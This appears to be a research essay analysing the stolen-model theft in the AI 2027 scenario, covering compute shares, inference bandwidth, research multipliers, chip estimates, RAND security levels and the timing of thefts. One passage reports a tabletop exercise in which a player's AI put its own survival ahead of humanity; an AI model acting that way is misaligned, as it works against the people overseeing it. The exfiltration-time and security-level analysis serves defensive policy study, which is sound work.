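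A fourfold difference is two doublings, or about 46 days. A follower that had done a tenth of the leader's research would be only two and a half months behind. A rival two months behind may therefore be close to the leader or hopelessly far back, depending on how fast the leader is accelerating.

For the same reason, a head start soon stops mattering. If DeepCent starts 11 months of research behind in April instead of level, it is only a day or two further behind on the calendar in December, because by then OpenBrain does 11 months of research in that time. In the long run, DeepCent gets higher speed from the theft, and it keeps that speed only as long as it can go on improving the stolen model.

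The length of the lead also depends on the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* allows that progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. If the same multipliers arrived five times more slowly, the final lead of 1.6 months would become nearly eight months. If they arrived five times faster, it would be nine days. The calculation leaves out the data centres that DeepCent would have time to build in the slow version.

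A different weakness of the 69-year research gap is that it assumes at least 69 years of useful research remain. If algorithms could improve for only another 20 years at human speed, OpenBrain would finish that research in early October and DeepCent about six weeks later. Their algorithms would then be equally good, and OpenBrain's remaining advantages would be its larger stock of chips and whatever it had done in those six weeks.

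### The scenario against events so far

The scenario sets the theft in February 2027, so it can't yet be checked against events. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Security specialists expect that to change. In a workshop poll that Dean cites, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030.

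*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario, compares the scenario's predictions with events. It found that AI progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027, some months later than the similar milestone in the scenario. That delay overstates the forecasting error, because 2027 was the year the scenario's writers thought most likely, while their median forecasts were somewhat later.

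The update calls the six-month Chinese lag basically right. An index that combines many benchmarks put the gap at about four months, but the update says the index probably understates it. If China were only four months behind, it should already have had a model about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it didn't seem to.

The scenario's clearest failure so far is its prediction that China would pool its AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds no sign that the government has merged the country's AI projects or made a priority of getting them more chips. This matters a great deal for the theft, because in the scenario DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute only because of the merger. AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and that a national project could bring together 10 per cent of the world total, against 15 to 20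 per cent for the leading American company. DeepSeek on its own had barely 1 per cent, while OpenAI had between 5 and 10. If DeepSeek stole OpenAI's best model, it would have a tenth to a fifth of OpenAI's compute to run it on.

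## Running the stolen model on half the compute

If China merges its AI research and a follower has half the leader's chips, the follower must split them between running copies of the stolen model and testing the ideas those copies produce. The shortage hurts testing more than it hurts running the copies.

### Copies against speed

Dean estimates the size of the leader's AI workforce by assuming it runs on 6 per cent of the leader's chips. In early 2027 that comes to 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 300,000 copies of a model the size of Agent-2 at 230 tokens a second each. Dean treats that speed as about 20 times the speed of human thought, so the copies do as much thinking as 6 million people.

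OpenBrain can also run fewer copies faster. In *AI 2027*, it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed in March 2027, which is again equivalent to 6 million people. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors, determines how much speed OpenBrain gains by running fewer copies.

To produce one token, the chips must read the model's weights and the copy's cache, a record of the text it has processed so far. By Dean's assumptions the weights take up 5 terabytes and each cache 0.025 terabytes. Many copies can share one reading of the weights, but each needs a separate reading of its own cache. If k chips, each with a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, hold one set of weights and serve n copies from it, each copy gets

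720k / (5 + 0.025n) tokens a second.

One chip serving 440 copies of the model gives each copy 45 tokens a second. Ten chips serving ten copies give each copy about 1,350, but a thousand chips arranged this way produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total as they would in the first arrangement. Dean doesn't say which arrangement the figure of 230 comes from. Four chips serving 300 copies reproduce it, and the table uses that arrangement for a follower with half as many chips. The table's last row uses Huawei chips instead.

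| Chips running AI researchers | Copies | Tokens a second, each | Equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, 6% of its chips | 300,000 | 230 | 6 million |
| Half the chips, same speed | 150,000 | 230 | 3 million |
| Half the chips, same number of copies | 300,000 | 144 | 3.8 million |
| Half the chips, 30 times human speed | 67,000 | 345 | 2 million |
| Half the processing power, Huawei chips | 156,000 | 115 | 1.6 million |

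If the follower keeps all 300,000 copies running, each slows by 37 per cent rather than half, because more copies share each reading of the weights.

The Huawei row is lower because of memory bandwidth. Dean expects OpenBrain to have its own inference chips by 2027, with twice the H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to processing power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C as 3.2 terabytes a second. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the 910C's processing power at about 0.76 of an H100's. A follower would need 263,000 of these chips to have half of OpenBrain's processing power, and they would provide 29 per cent of OpenBrain's bandwidth.

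The follower also has trouble linking enough small chips together. Four of OpenBrain's chips have as much bandwidth as 900 Ascends, but Huawei's CloudMatrix system links only 384. One CloudMatrix could run about 14 copies at 230 tokens a second, so the follower's whole stock could run 9,000. At half that speed, it could run 156,000. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) points out that links between the more distant chips would be slower.

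Much of this handicap depends on an American chip that Dean only forecast. Nvidia's B200 has 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and counts as 2.5 H100s, so it has less bandwidth relative to its processing power than the Ascend does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that Huawei's system has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. Huawei achieves this with five times as many chips and 4.1 times the electrical power.

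China also has many chips that are unusually well suited to running a stolen model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 has little processing power, but it has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many copies of a stolen model China could run.

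### Why the share stops at 6 per cent

Dean keeps the share this low because additional AI researchers would not have enough experiments to work on. Even at 6 per cent, the AI researchers have too few.

OpenBrain spends 14 per cent of its compute on experiments in early 2027, or about a million H100-equivalents. Its AI workforce is equal to 6 million people, so each AI researcher gets about ten minutes on one H100 for every hour of human-speed thinking. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024 and had roughly 1,000 employees. That is about ten H100s per person, or about 60 times what each AI researcher gets.

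A follower with half of OpenBrain's chips, split the same way, has half the workforce and half the experiments, so each AI researcher still gets ten minutes. If the follower doubles its share for running the model to 12 per cent, it matches OpenBrain's workforce. Each AI researcher then gets five minutes if the extra chips come from uses other than experiments, or under three if they come from experiments.

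How much the extra copies would help depends on whether thinking can replace experiments, and the evidence on that is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an economics paper with almost the same title as Forethought's, studies four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. It finds that labour and compute replace each other easily in its main model, but hardly at all in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Data from four companies aren't enough to show which model is right.

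*TasteVal* (2026) tests this more directly by measuring how efficiently AI models use experiments to solve research problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 got about 1.38 times as much out of its experiment compute when it did more thinking, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53 per cent. The same money would have paid for about 50 per cent more experiments, so on the central estimate the thinking was worse value. This supports Dean's decision to hold the share down, though a follower with spare H20s, which are much worse at running experiments, might as well use them for thinking.

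A better way for the follower to make up the shortfall is to stop serving customers. In early 2027, OpenBrain spends a combined 20 per cent of its compute on experiments and AI researchers, and another 20 per cent on customers. A follower with half the chips would have to spend 40 per cent of them to match OpenBrain's research. It could do this by serving no customers, while still giving training, synthetic data and monitoring the same shares as OpenBrain.

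OpenBrain could also drop its customers, but Dean expects them to bring in $140 billion in 2027, against a compute bill of $100 billion. A state-funded follower needs the revenue less.

A follower with half of OpenBrain's compute has to devote twice the share of it to research to keep up, which stops working as OpenBrain's own share grows. By the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain uses 41 per cent of its compute for experiments and AI researchers. The follower would need 82 per cent to match that, leaving 18 per cent for everything else. It would have about a fifth as much compute as OpenBrain for training, synthetic data and monitoring, so its copy of the stolen model would soon be out of date.

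### A threefold model and a fourfold speedup

Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's research speed in January 2027. DeepCent steals it in February and has a multiplier of 4 in April, on half the compute. This is odd, and a toy formula helps to show how odd:

m = 1 + (M − 1)r^a

Here M is the multiplier the leader gets from a model, m is the multiplier the follower gets from the same model, and r is the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. The exponent a measures how strongly the AI's contribution depends on compute. If a = 0, compute makes no difference, and if a = 1, halving the compute halves the contribution.

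For Agent-2, with M = 3 and r = 0.5, the follower gets a multiplier of 2 if a is 1 and 3 if a is 0. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute work at 40 per cent of the pace, which implies a = 0.4 and gives the follower a multiplier of about 2.5.

That guess covers only the loss of experiments, because it assumes that the number of researchers stays the same. A follower that keeps the leader's 6 per cent share also loses half its AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that AI research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, so the effort would halve. Progress would fall by less than half, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. Labour still matters, though, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that progress would probably slow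 dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower.

A rough figure for labour comes from AI Futures Project's model, in which research runs 25 times faster when AI makes the pool of talent 1,000 times larger. On a smooth curve through that point, halving the workforce cuts the pace of research to 72 per cent of its original level. Halving the experiments cuts it to 76 per cent, and halving both cuts it to 55 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.87. That exponent is probably too high, because the AI researchers in the model are also as good as the best humans, so some of the 25-fold speedup must come from their quality rather than their number.

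The table applies the formula to Agent-2 and to the AI that OpenBrain has in April and August.

| Exponent a | Agent-2 when new (M = 3) | OpenBrain's AI in April (M = 5) | OpenBrain's AI in August (M = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 19 |
| 0.87 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| DeepCent in the scenario | – | 4 | 10 |

No value of the exponent a gives DeepCent a multiplier of 4 with the January version of Agent-2. With a = 0.4, DeepCent would reach its April figure on half the compute if it had OpenBrain's latest AI, including Agent-3. The formula also errs in DeepCent's favor, because it assumes that DeepCent's human staff still do research at full speed. If the cut for fewer experiments applied to the whole multiplier, Agent-2 would give 2.3 instead of 2.5.

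DeepCent may have less than half of OpenBrain's compute. According to *AI 2027*, DeepCent's main site has 2 million H100-equivalents in February, which is 40 per cent of China's total. Dean gives OpenBrain an average of 7 million in the same quarter. To reach half of that, DeepCent would need another 1.5 million elsewhere, and would then be using 70 per cent of China's AI compute.

So something besides the stolen file must have helped. Further training is an obvious candidate, since Agent-2 is designed to keep learning and was already a little better in February than in January. But this training takes a lot of compute. OpenBrain uses three huge data centres to produce training data with Agent-2 and two more to update the weights. DeepCent has half as many chips and spends its first month or so just getting the model to run efficiently.

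The secrets that DeepCent keeps receiving probably matter more, because OpenBrain makes Agent-3 and Agent-4 by further training the large model it built in 2026. Dean expects no large new runs in 2027 of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A thief with Agent-2 therefore also has the foundation of its successors. Agent-2 took about 2 × 10^28 operations to train, and Agent-3 needs only about half as many on top of that.

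If spies quickly passed on the March breakthroughs behind Agent-3, DeepCent could start applying them to its own copy. The leak is plausible, since Dean puts the number of compromised OpenBrain employees in April at three. But OpenBrain trains Agent-3 from March to August, and DeepCent, using the same share of half as many chips, would need ten months for the same training. By April it could have finished only a little of it.

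DeepCent's own researchers could also make up part of the difference. Agent-2 is weak at judging which experiments are worth running, and DeepCent's staff have years of practice at getting results from few chips. Their judgement might raise the multiplier from 2.5 towards 3, but it seems unlikely to reach 4 in two months. A multiplier of 2.5 to 3 in April seems more plausible.

### Half the pace in August

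*AI 2027* attributes DeepCent's slower pace in August mainly to its compute deficit. If AI's contribution to research is proportional to compute, halving the chips cuts a multiplier of 25 to 13, about half the pace. But under Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guess about experiments (a = 0.4), DeepCent would have a multiplier of 19 if its AI were as good as OpenBrain's. The shortage of chips would then explain about 6 of the 15 points between OpenBrain's 25 and DeepCent's 10, and an older model would explain most of the rest.

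With a = 0.87, the shortage accounts for 11 of the 15 points, and the scenario's explanation holds. The two cases differ in whether DeepCent lets its AI workforce shrink along with its chips. It has no obvious reason to, since running more copies takes only another 6 per cent of its compute.

American sabotage accounts for one more point at most. The rest comes from DeepCent using AI about as good as OpenBrain had three to six weeks earlier. Compute is partly responsible for that lag too, because a developer with half the chips improves its model more slowly through the spring and summer. Compute may well be the main reason DeepCent falls behind over the whole period. But it explains less of the gap in speed on a given day in August, and doubling DeepCent's chips that day would not close the gap.

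### Why America Wins

*Why America Wins*, an essay by AI Futures Project, bases its case on America's fivefold advantage in chips. That advantage should last until at least 2027 or 2028, because Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025 and export controls made their compute about 60 per cent more expensive. China stays within three to six months of the lead because it pools its chips while American companies compete with each other, and because everyone's algorithms leak.

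The essay doesn't calculate the three to six months from the difference in compute. If AI speeds up research as sharply as in the scenario, the same difference in chips could leave China weeks or most of a year behind, depending on the month.

Some readers who thought the essay's predecessor underrated China pointed to Chinese chipmaking. AI Futures Project replies that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, lacks the advanced lithography machines that only one Dutch company makes, and so won't catch up before the early 2030s. Somala and Bye's estimates from September 2026 support this forecast. They expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and to remain around four years behind through 2030. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's immediate problem to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory needed to run a large model.

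China's electricity supply is a stronger objection than the essay suggests. Electricity is no use without chips, as the essay says, but cheap power makes poor chips more useful. Huawei can build a system that outperforms Nvidia's because its customers can afford to power five times as many chips. Cheap power won't get China more high-bandwidth memory, though.

AI Futures Project grants for the sake of argument that China might have two to four times as many good researchers, but says this advantage would matter little if 1,000 times the talent makes research only 25 times faster. The numbers don't support that conclusion. On a smooth curve through the same point, twice the talent makes research 1.4 times faster and four times the talent makes it 1.9 times faster. Twice the talent would be enough to offset having half the experiment compute.

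A sounder reply is that human numbers stop mattering once both sides have AI researchers, because a few thousand more staff add little to a workforce equal to 3 million people. That also limits what a thief gains from talented staff, at least once the stolen model can do most of their work.

One reader objected that the scenario leaves out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's best chips come from. An invasion would stop the leader's supply of new chips without taking away the ones it has, so it would matter most if AI progress turned out to be slow. AI Futures Project also concedes that timing matters, and expects China to be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s.

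American policy has also moved away from the tighter export controls hoped for in the essay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes Nvidia's H200 as substantially more powerful than any chip previously available for export to China, with over six times the processing power of the H20. The Institute for Progress counts 250,000 H200s made for Chinese buyers before Nvidia reportedly moved some production to newer chips. Those H200s would increase China's compute by about a tenth.

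### Who has how many chips

ChinaTalk put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million, close to the 15 per cent in *Why America Wins*. ChinaTalk also estimated the total from how much computing Chinese users need and got the same number. This second estimate adds only limited support, because it assumes that only 20 per cent of China's chips are busy at any moment. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million.

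Other estimates look much lower. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, gives China 5 per cent of the world's computing power. China's share is 11.5 per cent when measured by electricity use, because its chips are less efficient. The 5 per cent figure rests on data from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling through 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or another 3 per cent of the world total. ChinaTalk also counts about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, which add 5 per cent. Including both brings China's share to 13 per cent, so most of the disagreement is about which chips to count.

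The rented chips are less useful than the others for running a stolen model. Their foreign owner can cut off access, and China would have to put the model's weights, its most valuable secret, in someone else's data centre.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The next table compares possible followers with OpenAI and gives the multiplier each would get from a model that triples OpenAI's research speed. The last row, for DeepSeek, uses AI Futures Project's figure of about 1 per cent of world compute.

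| Follower, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute | Multiplier, a = 0.4 | Multiplier, a = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of China's compute, with rented chips | 1.4 million | 80% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Half of the chips inside China | 0.9 million | 51% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.2 million | 11% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

A merged project in China would have had almost exactly half of OpenAI's compute, which is the share *AI 2027* assumes. OpenAI spent about half of its compute in 2025 on serving customers, so the merged project would have had about as much compute for research as OpenAI did if it served no customers. Without a merger, DeepSeek would gain much less from the same theft.

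The rival probably has less than half the compute now. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again in 2026, to the equivalent of 7 million H100s, which matches Dean's figure for OpenBrain in early 2027. To keep up, China would need 7 million inside its borders, about 5 million more than it had. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, each about half as powerful as an H100. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) puts Huawei's share of the Chinese market at 28% in the first half of the year. If Huawei's share of computing power is the same, all suppliers together would add the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, roughly half of what China would need to add.

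Rented compute may grow faster. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that China's access to foreign clouds will rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The extra compute would help Chinese developers more with their own models than with a stolen one.

The chips in China may also perform worse than their specifications suggest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performs at 60 per cent of an H100, while Huawei's specifications imply 76 per cent. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. A good coding model could help fix such problems, but *AI 2027* allows Agent-2 a month to do so, which is optimistic given that DeepCent's engineers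 have already had years to work on the same mixture of chips.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, 7 per cent as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A thief using every Ascend 910C there could run about 62,000 copies of a model like Agent-2 at ten times human speed. The copies would do as much thinking as 620,000 people, but there would be no chips left at Horinger to test their ideas.

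## Which model is stolen, and how often

A stolen model's usefulness depends on its age as well as the thief's chips. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's research speed when it is new, so each year brings two more years of progress than humans would make alone. By August, OpenBrain's latest AI brings 24 extra years. A thief still running the copy it stole in February would gain a twelfth as much, even with equal chips.

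Real models also become outdated quickly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, an open-source Chinese model, matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at acting as an agent. By then, anyone who had stolen Opus 4.8 would have had roughly what everyone else could download. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is more valuable, and that one that speeds up research fivefold, for example, could help a lagging country overtake the leader. This claim seems too strong for a thief with half the chips, which would get a speedup of only 3 to 4 times from the same model.

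### Agent-1 now or Agent-2 later

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders have to decide in mid-2026 when to use what may be their only chance to steal a model. They could take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain becoming too secure to steal from.

The scenario doesn't show which choice is better, but a small example illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose the follower's own AI multiplies its research speed by 1.3 for the next six months and by 1.5 for the six months after that. Stealing Agent-1 would raise the multiplier to 1.5 immediately. Stealing Agent-2, available in six months, would raise it to 2.5 on half the leader's chips.

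| Choice | Research in 12 months, at human-only speed | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 16.8 months | – |
| Steal Agent-1 now | 18 months | 1.2 months |
| Steal Agent-2 in six months | 22.8 months | 6 months |

If a theft of Agent-1 has an 80 per cent chance of success, it gains the follower about one month of research on average. Waiting to steal Agent-2 is better if that theft has more than a 16 per cent chance of success. At 50 per cent, waiting gains three months on average.

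The follower could also try to steal both models. The early theft would then be worth it only if it reduced the chance of getting Agent-2 by less than 16 percentage points. The victim would probably improve its security after the first theft, enough to reduce that chance by more than 16 points.

These numbers slightly understate Agent-1's value, because the follower could train it further. If that raised the multiplier to 1.8 in the second half of the year, the follower would need a 40 per cent chance of getting Agent-2 to justify waiting. But Agent-2 took about five times as much computation to train as Agent-1, and OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and Agent-4 on the same foundation. A follower that stole Agent-1 would have to train an equivalent foundation itself.

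The same reasoning favours waiting beyond February. By June OpenBrain has a multiplier of 10, and a thief with the June model and half the chips might get nearly 8. While the leader is accelerating, a much better model is always a few months away, so the main reason to steal now is fear that the leader's security will soon be too strong to breach.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, also has China steal Agent-2. This time DeepCent is over six months behind, while OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors. Securing OpenBrain alone would not help much, because China could steal a model nearly as good from whichever competitor had the worst security.

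### How quickly security can improve

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level should stop more capable attackers than the level below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
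| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Intelligence agencies in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state.

By Dean's definition, a developer reaches a level when it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing its best model within two months. Dean put companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in late 2024, with Google possibly at SL3. OpenBrain reaches SL3 in 2026, SL4 by August 2027 and SL5 in December. It is therefore still at about SL3 when China makes stealing Agent-2 a top priority.

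Dean polled security professionals at two workshops, 27 of them in November 2024 and 10 in January 2025.

| Statement | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030 | 27 | 21 agreed, 4 neutral, 2 disagreed |
| No company will reach SL5 without government help and a legal requirement or strong incentive | 27 | 17 agreed, 5 neutral, 5 disagreed |
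| With over $100 billion and top priority, the government could get a whole AI project to SL5 in under six months | 27 | 6 agreed, 6 neutral, 15 disagreed |
| The American government would discover a theft in 2027 within a month | 10 | 47% chance |
| If it learned that China had stolen a model that was very good at hacking, it would act urgently to reach SL5 within six months | 10 | 33% chance |

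Multiplying the last two answers gives only a 15 per cent chance that America both discovers a theft quickly and then reaches SL5 quickly. *AI 2027* is more optimistic about discovery, which takes under a month in its scenario, but the move from SL3 to SL5 takes about a year.

The samples are small, and people who attend AI security workshops are probably more worried about theft than most. Little history exists to check their answers against. RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked, but leaking a model is easier than stealing it from a developer that is trying to prevent theft.

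The security commitments companies had published by 2025 were well short of what the polls suggest they need. The highest level Google DeepMind recommended was SL4, for AI that had largely replaced human researchers. OpenAI described one security standard and promised to define a stricter one later. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, was not meant to stop states that specifically target the company. Its next standard was supposed to stop them, but Anthropic had not yet said how. All three left themselves room to do less if their competitors did less.

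*Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* criticises Anthropic for weakening its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing that it was in force. The standard no longer had to stop employees from stealing the weights if they had any access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not so sure, because outsiders don't know how many employees have that access.

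Stronger security slows research, but the scenario's figures suggest that OpenBrain should accept a large slowdown to avoid the theft. OpenBrain does about 50 months of research between April and August 2027, and the theft reduces its lead over DeepCent by 24 to 34 months. It could lose half of its research in those four months and still be at least as far ahead as it is after the theft. The slowdown might be smaller than that. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would cover only small groups.

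But a company that slowed down this much on its own would lose its lead to American competitors, who are only three to nine months behind OpenBrain in the scenario. This is a good argument for requiring the same security of every leading developer.

### Why China steals only one model

After the theft, OpenBrain restricts the outgoing connections from its data centres. *AI 2027* estimates that a similar theft of Agent-3, which takes up about 10 terabytes, would now take over three months. China could mount a larger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would know about it in advance.

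The three months matter because DeepCent is only two months behind. By the time it had a complete copy of Agent-3, its own model would probably be better. A second theft helps only if it takes less time than the thief needs to catch up on its own, so a closer follower has to steal faster.

In August some Chinese officials still want to try again, while others prefer action against Taiwan. The scenario doesn't say that either group gets its way.

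In a forum discussion after the scenario came out, one of its writers called the number of thefts a toss-up and found it very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. The team settled on one theft mainly because OpenBrain and the government could easily slow down a second theft a lot, and because China was too close behind to gain much from it.

A reviewer who commented on the scenario before its release thought a second theft more likely than not. The reviewer argued that models were getting smaller and relying more on reinforcement learning, so restricting connections would protect them less. A thief might also be able to compress what it stole, or get much of the benefit through distillation (training its own model on the stolen model's outputs). The reviewer still considered a single theft plausible.

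Dean's own forecast partly supports the reviewer. It has the best model shrinking from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December. If stealing 10 terabytes takes three months, stealing 5 takes six weeks, which is about as long as DeepCent's lag in December, so a second theft would still gain DeepCent almost nothing. But a one-terabyte model would take only nine days and could be well worth stealing. The scenario's case for a single theft therefore depends heavily on the best models staying large.

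### What a second theft would do to the lead

Agent-4 multiplies OpenBrain's research speed by 50. If DeepCent got Agent-4 in September 2027, without any delay, its multiplier on half the chips would be between 28 and 38, depending on how strongly compute affects research speed. DeepCent's own AI gives it a multiplier of about 21 at that point, if the multiplier grows steadily between Dean's figures for August and December.

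Even at 38, DeepCent's own AI would catch up with the stolen copy in a little over three weeks. In that time the copy would add about seven months of human-speed research, which OpenBrain does in four days.

The theft would help DeepCent much more if it could improve the stolen model as fast as OpenBrain improves the original. The next table compares the two cases, using Dean's multipliers for OpenBrain and assuming the first theft brought DeepCent level with OpenBrain in April.

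| Second theft in September | OpenBrain's calendar lead in December |
|---|---|
| None | 7 weeks |
| DeepCent uses Agent-4 until its own AI is better | 7 weeks, less about a day |
| DeepCent improves Agent-4 at OpenBrain's pace, strong dependence on compute | 3 weeks |
| DeepCent improves Agent-4 at OpenBrain's pace, weak dependence on compute | 10 days |

The bottom two rows are optimistic for DeepCent. They leave out American sabotage, and DeepCent lost its last spy at OpenBrain in August, so it would have to discover OpenBrain's later improvements on its own. It could instead steal a new model every few weeks, which would keep its copy up to date without any algorithmic secrets. A single extra theft does little at this stage because OpenBrain is improving so fast. Earlier in the year, when OpenBrain's multiplier was growing more slowly, a stolen copy would have stayed useful for longer.

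### Starting with a stolen superhuman coder

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also runs a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 players about the arrival of advanced AI. Its *About Us* describes over 30 runs. Each begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. The organisers start there because they think events up to that point are much easier to predict than what follows.

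This is a more serious theft than the one in the scenario, where China steals Agent-2 and the superhuman coder is Agent-3. It also better fits Dean's April multiplier for DeepCent, which is too high for Agent-2 on half of OpenBrain's chips.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one of these exercises. Each half-hour round covers a few months, and dice determine the AI's values. Adler's AI would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

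Most runs end with superintelligence, and a few with a world war. They can't show how much the theft contributes to either outcome, because every run begins with the model already stolen. Runs in which China had failed to steal the model would be a useful comparison, although the dice and the players' choices would still make any difference hard to measure.

### A tenfold model and late security

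In a hypothetical from another forum argument, a company with weak security builds a model that can speed up AI research tenfold, mainly for commercial reasons. China steals the model immediately. The American government then secures the company, so China can't steal later models, but America now has to race to stay ahead. If strong security had been in place beforehand, America would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

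A rough calculation supports this. With half the chips, China would get a multiplier of about 6 to 8 from the stolen model. If both sides started level and each kept a constant speed for six months, America would do 60 months of research and China 35 to 47. America's lead would be between five weeks and two and a half months. If China instead had its own AI with a multiplier of 2, it would do 12 months of research, and America would gain nearly five months on top of any lead it already had.

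The government might be involved earlier than this argument assumes. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave a government-led project a 34 per cent chance of building the first tenfold model, with a range of 11 to 61. A private company is therefore more likely to build it, and the government would then probably be securing that company's project in a hurry.

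### Less room to slow down

A participant in the same forum discussion gave an example of how theft could discourage a leader from slowing down for safety. With a model that automates 90 per cent of AI research, the leader expects to reach superintelligence in eight months at full speed. The follower steals the model but has a fifth of the compute, so it should need 40 months, which appears to leave the leader plenty of time.

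Neither side is sure of these figures. The leader thinks the follower might need as little as five months, so it can't count on winning even at full speed. Without the theft, the follower would first need at least 12 months to build a similar model, so the leader could count on 17 months and spend more than half its compute on safety.

The example assumes that a fifth of the compute means a fifth of the speed. If research depends on compute as weakly as Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, the follower would need only about 15 months instead of 40. The leader could then pause for seven months rather than 32, even if it were certain of its estimates.

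*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that better security could encourage racing by raising the stakes for both sides. The essay's reasoning is that easy theft makes winning less valuable, because the winner won't be the only one with the technology for long, and makes losing less frightening. It presents this as a possible drawback and doesn't claim that security does more harm than good. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* considers the two extremes. If anyone could steal a finished model, nobody would have a commercial reason to pay for one. If theft were impossible, whoever developed the technology first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race.

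The commercial half of this argument is weak. The big technology companies planned huge investments for 2025, even though security at leading AI companies was then far too weak to stop a state. They could do this because they would keep their customers even if a model were stolen. As Banerjee points out, a thief without enough chips couldn't compete with OpenAI on price.

The argument works better for governments, which care more about military power than revenue. Supporters compare AI to nuclear weapons, where countries race harder if they don't know how many warheads the other side has. A government that can steal its rival's best model at least knows how good that model is. But unlike a count of warheads, a stolen model also speeds up the thief's research. The leader could instead let its rival test the model without handing over the weights, although the rival couldn't easily check that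 it was testing the best one.

Even for governments, easy theft removes the reason to race only if the follower can catch up completely. A follower with half the leader's chips usually stays weeks or months behind, and in an intelligence explosion a government may consider that lead decisive. The leader would still want to win, and it would have less time to make its AI safe.

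## The AI Futures Model: a better model also chooses better experiments

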